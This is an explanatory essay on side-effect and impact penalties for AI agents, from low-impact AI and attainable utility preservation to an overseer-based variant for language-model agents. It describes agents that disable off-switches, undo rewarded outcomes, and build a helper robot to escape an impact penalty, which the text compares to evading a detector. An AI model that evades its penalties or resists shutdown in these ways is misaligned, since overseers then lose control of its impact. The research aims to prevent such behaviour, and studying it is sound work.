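A suitable reference would be a model trained from the beginning to expect AIs to behave well, but nobody has trained one. The constitution takes its place by describing the conduct Anthropic wants. It gives a developer something to aim at in situations no test covers, but it doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate a KL divergence. In the advice data, Claude judged how well each answer agreed with the constitution, so any systematic errors in its judgment could pass into the trained model.

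## Side effects: comparing the world with what would have happened

A detector finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for. A robot carrying a box across a room could break a vase, scratch the floor or block a door, and its designers can't write a separate penalty for everything it might damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for discouraging change in general, because the world is already fairly good by our own standards and a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. A penalty on change needs a reference state of the world to compare with the actual one.

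### The world in which the AI stayed off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the task, R measures how much difference the AI makes to the world, and μ sets the weight of R. u has an upper limit, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a very large R.

The reference is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. In the thought experiment, the start signal has to pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives that world a definite probability. R compares the likely future if the signal arrives (X) with the likely future if it doesn't (¬X).

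KL divergence can't measure this difference because it is always infinite. A running AI is certain in one case and impossible in the other, which leads to the same division by zero as the fully suppressed toy model. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world more coarsely, by millions or billions of unrelated variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a list of values for all of them, one possible penalty is

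R = the largest value of |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)| over all lists V.

The list leaves out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these variables in the process. Making breakfast for an unpredictable voter may decide a very close election, but if nobody could have foreseen that effect, the probabilities hardly change and R stays small.

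Another of their proposals resembles a membership inference attack. An observer fifty years later receives randomly chosen pieces of evidence about the world and tries to tell whether the AI ever ran. The more evidence the observer needs, the lower the AI's impact. The printed formula uses the amount of evidence as the penalty. This would penalize an AI for being hard to detect, so a working version would have to reverse it.

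An AI that matched the reference perfectly would be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow the intended effect. In one example, an asteroid is approaching and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each AI has to keep its impact low only in the world where the other AI is off. In that world the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate changes very little. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is on.

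### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with reinforcement learning agents and pointed out that a penalty on side effects involves two separate choices. At each step t, their agent receives

task reward − β · d(s_t; s′_t),

where s_t is the current state of the world and β is the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose the baseline s′_t, which is the state to compare with, and the deviation measure d, which says how much a difference counts. They tested combinations of the two in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square.

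The simplest baseline is the starting state, which penalizes the agent for every change, even the movement of a clock's hands. In the Sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. The world can't return to its starting state once the customer has eaten, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The world would change even without the agent, just as the retrained model in the toy case still names the employer in 20% of trials.

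The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer also eats the sushi if the agent does nothing. But it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing, which is called offsetting. In the Vase gridworld, a belt carries a vase toward an edge, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue for the vase being intact. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt. This happens because the baseline doesn't include the result the designer wanted.

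The third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, in the same step in which it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone.

The table shows what agents did when the deviation measure was one of the two better ones, relative reachability or attainable utility.

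| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | took the dish off the belt | left the vase safe |
| Inaction | left the dish alone | usually put the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | left the dish alone | left the vase safe |

One version of relative reachability passed the Vase test even with the inaction baseline. It did not penalize changes that the agent could still reverse, so lifting the vase created no penalty for the agent to offset.

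### Measuring how much has changed

Earlier work on safe exploration was often based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. By that criterion, breaking one vase is as bad as breaking a hundred, because the agent can't return to the baseline in either case. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a third gridworld, where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it remains movable. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, since it ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on returning to the baseline was therefore equally large for both, and the agent took the shorter path whichever baseline was used.

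Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the average of γ^N under the best plan for getting from x to y,

where N is the number of steps and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and an unreachable state has 0. The deviation is the average loss over all possible states s:

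d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/number of states) · Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Suppose there are 100 states and γ is 1. If pushing the box into the corner makes 40 of them unreachable and pushing it to the right makes 5 unreachable, the deviations are 0.40 and 0.05. In the experiments, agents with this measure pushed the box to the right.

The method sums over every state and needs the reachability of each state from every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of states. This is feasible for a gridworld but not for anything much larger.

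### Keeping other goals attainable

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Its method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. The designer's real goal is unknown, but breaking a vase makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the designer's.

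For each auxiliary goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Q_i(s, ∅)].

Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Here is an example with three auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default. The agent can take a shortcut and knock over a vase, or step around the vase.

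| Auxiliary goal | Q if the agent does nothing | Q if it knocks over the vase | Q if it steps aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in the vase | 8 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Keep the floor clean | 6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| Stand by the window | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |

Knocking over the vase changes the three values by 8, 1 and 1, a total of 10. The values for doing nothing add up to 20, so the penalty is 0.67 · 10/20, or 0.335. Stepping aside changes the three values by a total of 0.4, so its penalty is 0.013. If the detour takes two more steps than the shortcut, it is still penalized much less than breaking the vase.

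The penalty also applies when the agent gets closer to the window, although that change is an improvement. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that prevents its own shutdown can pursue almost every goal better than one that has been shut down, so it would avoid a penalty on losses alone but would incur a large one if all changes were penalized.

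"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tested AUP and several variants in five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals for the agent. In the first, the agent had to push a crate without wedging it into a corner. In the second, it had to get past a person without bumping into them. In the third, an off-switch would end the episode unless the agent disabled it, and the best result was for the agent to accept shutdown with its task unfinished. The fourth, with a vase on a conveyor belt, tested for offsetting, and the fifth, with a pallet moving toward a person, tested for interference.

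| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| AUP | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passed | passed | failed | passed | failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passed | passed | passed | failed | passed |
| AUP, losses only | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
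| AUP without looking ahead | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passed | passed | failed | failed | passed |

The failures correspond to the choice of baseline, as they did in Krakovna and colleagues' tests. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains, so the table is only weak evidence that measuring effects on goals works better than measuring effects on states.

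In the off-switch test, an agent with the starting-state baseline disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' version but not in Krakovna and colleagues' version. This may be because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each test and kept the best, while Turner and colleagues report that this agent left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. With λ above 1, an AUP agent never finishes an ordinary task, because reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces all auxiliary values to zero. The penalty is then exactly λ, so the agent earns 1 − λ, which is negative.

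Five random goals were enough in the crate world. It is surprising that they worked at all, because a random goal is very unlikely to encode anything specific about crates. Turner and colleagues infer that the ability to achieve one goal is closely tied to the ability to achieve others.

### A larger world

These gridworlds each have a few dozen states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and noted that neither relative reachability nor AUP was ready for large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent moves among the cells and earns reward for creating or removing some of them. Green cells don't affect the reward, but many green patterns are fragile, and the agent can destroy them by accident.

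In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted AUP to four SafeLife tasks. Learning dozens of auxiliary goals would have taken too long, so they used a single one. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a small network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to maximize that reward before starting its real task with the AUP penalty.

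The side effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those the same world would have had without the agent's influence. This inaction baseline is easy to compute in a simulator. The agent trained on the stepwise comparison instead, so the score is a fairly independent check on the penalty.

The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a third agent, whose penalty counted every cell that differed from the starting state.

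| Task | AUP: reward | AUP: side effects | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | slightly higher | 28% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | lower | 63% | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

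In the three tasks where nothing changes by itself, the starting state is nearly the same as the inaction baseline, and penalizing change from the starting state prevented side effects at least as well as AUP did. This penalty failed in the task with random yellow cells, where the agent wandered without achieving much.

AUP's results varied with the randomly generated levels. On the first task, the same settings left 28% of the side effects in one set of runs and just over half in another. Adding auxiliary goals should make the penalty more reliable, and it did in the gridworlds, but the SafeLife agents did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues had no explanation for this.

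### Effects that arrive later

With the stepwise baseline, AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworld tests only when it looked ahead. This is necessary because the baseline takes the agent's earlier actions as given. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the break counts as the default outcome. Both teams therefore simulate what would happen if the agent stopped acting, starting once from the state after its action and once from the state after doing nothing. They then compare the two futures.

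The correction can be large. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which it can disable the off-switch. Without simulation, disabling it in the first step changes little, because the agent could still do so in the second. With Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.996, the penalty is 1. It rises to 250 if disabling the switch is compared with the shutdown that inaction would lead to.

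Looking ahead still gives the agent no reason to prevent damage it has already set in motion. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to go to the store. It opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once outside, it compares each further action with doing nothing. The vase would break if it did nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away and gains nothing by closing the door.

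With AUP, closing the door would even increase the agent's penalty. Closing the door saves the vase, which changes what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing, and AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. If the vase accounts for one point of penalty, the agent's total penalty is one point if it leaves the door open and two if it closes it.

The ordinary inaction baseline handles this case correctly. If the agent had never acted, it would still be at home with the door closed and the vase intact, so closing the door reduces its penalty. But this is also offsetting, since the agent undoes part of its own earlier action. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect was the purpose of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo its effects where possible. Keeping the vase from breaking was the reason for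 lifting it off the belt, so the agent should not undo that.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method returns to the ordinary inaction baseline. They reason that a side effect matters because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A broken vase rules out every later task that involves the vase. The agent therefore earns an additional reward for the tasks it could still do, where each possible task i is to reach some state of the world. If the environment is deterministic, this reward at the end of an episode is

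β · Σ F(i) · γ^max(n_i, n′_i).

F(i) is the probability of task i, which is the same for every task. The agent would need n_i steps to complete task i from where it is now, and n′_i steps if it had done nothing so far.

The maximum is meant to prevent interference. Without n′_i, the agent would earn more by taking the sushi off the belt, because some future tasks involve sushi. With it, those tasks add no reward whatever the agent does, since inaction would have let the customer eat the dish. If γ = 0.95 and a task would take 12 steps after inaction, the term is 0.95¹² = 0.54. An agent that could do the task in 5 steps still gets 0.54, but one that has made the task impossible gets 0. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when nothing is random and the agent has no other reward, no plan earns more than following the baseline.

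The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The vase here stands in the agent's path. In the last two columns, the agent collects coins among boxes that can get stuck. The future-task agents used a small neural network to estimate the distances.

| Additional reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
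| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With exact distances, the version with a baseline had no unwanted effects in the first four tests, but the calculation for three boxes ran out of memory. The errors in the last row therefore come from the approximation, which any larger environment would also need.

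This method allows offsetting, so an agent could again put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the task reward should prevent this. The designer can reward the agent for every step in which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue. They consider this reasonable because the designer only has to say what the task is meant to achieve, not list everything that could go wrong.

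In their survey *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to outweigh the side effects of keeping it done. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns reward gradually. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and suggest a baseline that uses a causal model of the task. The agent would leave the effects of reaching the goal in place and would be free to undo the rest. This would distinguish the vase case from the door case, but someone has to supply the causal model, and the idea covers only tasks with a clear goal state.

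### When inaction is dangerous or undefined

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot but not for a self-driving car. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a car on a winding road that will crash within seconds if the agent does nothing at any moment. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash that would have spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Using a baseline from the start of the trip doesn't help if the agent took over while the car was already moving, because doing nothing from then on would also have led to a crash.

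In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline doesn't have to be safe, because it only represents what happens by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. This is a good answer for the sushi, which the customer will eat with or without the agent. It is less convincing for the car, whose passengers are in danger only because they rely on the agent to steer. A better reference for the car would be one that follows the road, but a designer would have to define such a default separately for every job. Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

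For other agents, it isn't clear what doing nothing means. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid the question by comparing against a world in which the AI never started. But that world differs from one in which the AI is on and idle, because people react to the AI's presence. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can see whether it is running.

Chance also makes the comparison difficult, because small actions can change the weather weeks later. A sufficiently accurate simulation would therefore show large differences between the real world and any baseline. An agent penalized heavily for these differences would never act, while one penalized lightly could do real damage. Lindner and colleagues, following Armstrong and Levinstein, propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves. For example, the agent's walk through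 a garden changes which days will be rainy but not how likely rain is.

In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, there is a 10% chance that a visitor will enter the room and knock over a vase. They want an agent that doesn't stop the visitor in those cases and doesn't break the vase in the others. Matching the 10% probability isn't enough, because it matters which events the agent caused. An agent could match it by always stopping the visitor and then breaking the vase itself 10% of the time. Ruling this out requires comparing each outcome with what would have happened under the same chance events, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulator. In unlearning, an average over random seeds is good enough, because it doesn't matter which of the possible retrained models the result resembles.

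### Harmless changes, and how strong the penalty should be

Distance from a baseline doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. With a larger penalty, the AI would shut the plant down, and with a smaller one, it would still choose the toxic reaction. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

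AUP can account for such differences if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that involve clean air and healthy neighbors. But then the designer is again listing what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Random goals required no such list and succeeded in the gridworld experiments, but nearly every large change in those worlds was bad.

A designer must also choose the weight of the penalty, λ, which is much like β in RLHF. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This seemed to work in the gridworlds. Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure for a very powerful AI and thought it unsafe. A designer might lower the weight a million times without any effect, and the next small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. There may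 be no safe range in between. If people would report and discuss anything the AI did, every action would have a large impact, so the AI could only have no impact or a large one.

The published experiments don't settle this, because their agents could do only limited damage. They do show that an agent fails without doing harm when the penalty is too strong. In SafeLife, AUP agents became more cautious at a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

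### Building a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Stuart Armstrong describes how an agent could exploit this by building a second agent.

In his gridworld, the agent earns reward when any robot presses a blue button. The penalty depends on a single auxiliary goal, which is to reach a red button quickly. With the stepwise baseline, the agent can escape the penalty as follows:

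1. It assembles a helper robot without legs. The agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the helper to stay still for two turns and then to pursue the blue button by any means.
3. It gives the helper legs and switches it on. During the two idle turns the helper can't get in the way, so the agent's own route to the red button is as short as ever.
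4. It does nothing from then on. The penalty compares its action with doing nothing, so it is zero forever, whatever the helper does.

Simulating several steps ahead doesn't necessarily close the loophole. If the simulation assumes that the agent follows a certain plan, the agent can program the helper to behave well while the agent follows that plan and to act freely once the agent departs from it. The trick fails if the assumed plan is to do nothing, as in the gridworld experiments, because the agent really does nothing and the helper can't tell the simulation from reality.

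The ordinary inaction baseline works better, but a helper can still partly get around the penalty. Suppose the agent starts eight steps from the red button and is penalized whenever it could reach the button in fewer. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the agent would have to take a longer route to avoid the penalty. A helper can use the corridor without penalty because only the agent's distance counts. The helper still can't walk over the red button without triggering the penalty, since the agent could then collect the auxiliary reward just by waiting. With a helper, the penalty therefore stops the red button from being pressed, but it doesn't stop the agent from gaining the power to press it, as it was meant to.

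Penalties on lost abilities are harder to avoid. An agent that gives its only legs to the helper can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty unless the helper obeys its orders. *Subagents and impact measures*, a summary of the argument, concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty permits, but not weaker.

The penalty could count the helper's abilities too, but it would then need a definition of a helper. Armstrong notes that the agent could get the same result by rolling a boulder onto the blue button. A boulder can't try to reach the red button, so it makes little sense to measure how quickly it could do so. The agent might not need another object at all. If it disabled its own ability to turn, it could walk straight past the red button without ever being able to reach it.

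Armstrong constructed these cases by hand; an agent did not discover them in training. A penalty with many auxiliary goals would also impose many more conditions on the helper. He argues that a capable agent could still satisfy them, and that it only needs to reduce its penalty, not eliminate it. This resembles evading a detector, because the measured impact falls while the real impact does not.

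### Penalties for language-model agents

Work on these penalties has continued, though *Low-impact agency*, a review by Naiff and Goel (2023), still called a formal definition of low impact elusive. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three obstacles to using the original version: it requires computing the best achievable reward for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of harmful actions.

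Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that gives an action a score. At each step, the main agent has several candidate actions and rates how useful each one is. One candidate is always a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The method picks the action with the highest value of

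usefulness(a) − λ · Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|,

where q_i(a) is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. It is enough that their scores for a risky action differ from their scores for the baseline.

The weight λ adjusts itself during use. After each action, someone or something records a loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the new weight is

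λ + η · (ℓ − α).

α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005. λ therefore returns to where it started after one violation and 19 safe actions, which is a violation rate of 5%. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

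They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, with a deliberately misaligned agent and weaker overseers. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that record unethical actions. In both tests, the violation rate came close to the chosen target, and in the games the agent kept most of its reward.

This largely solves the problem of choosing λ, but only when the system can detect a violation afterwards and survive it. The weight rises only after harm has occurred, so the method suits frequent small violations better than a single catastrophic one. The baseline action also has to be safe, which raises the question of the car again. An action that every overseer scores exactly like the baseline receives no penalty at any λ, so the guarantee depends on at least one overseer scoring a harmful action differently from the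 baseline.
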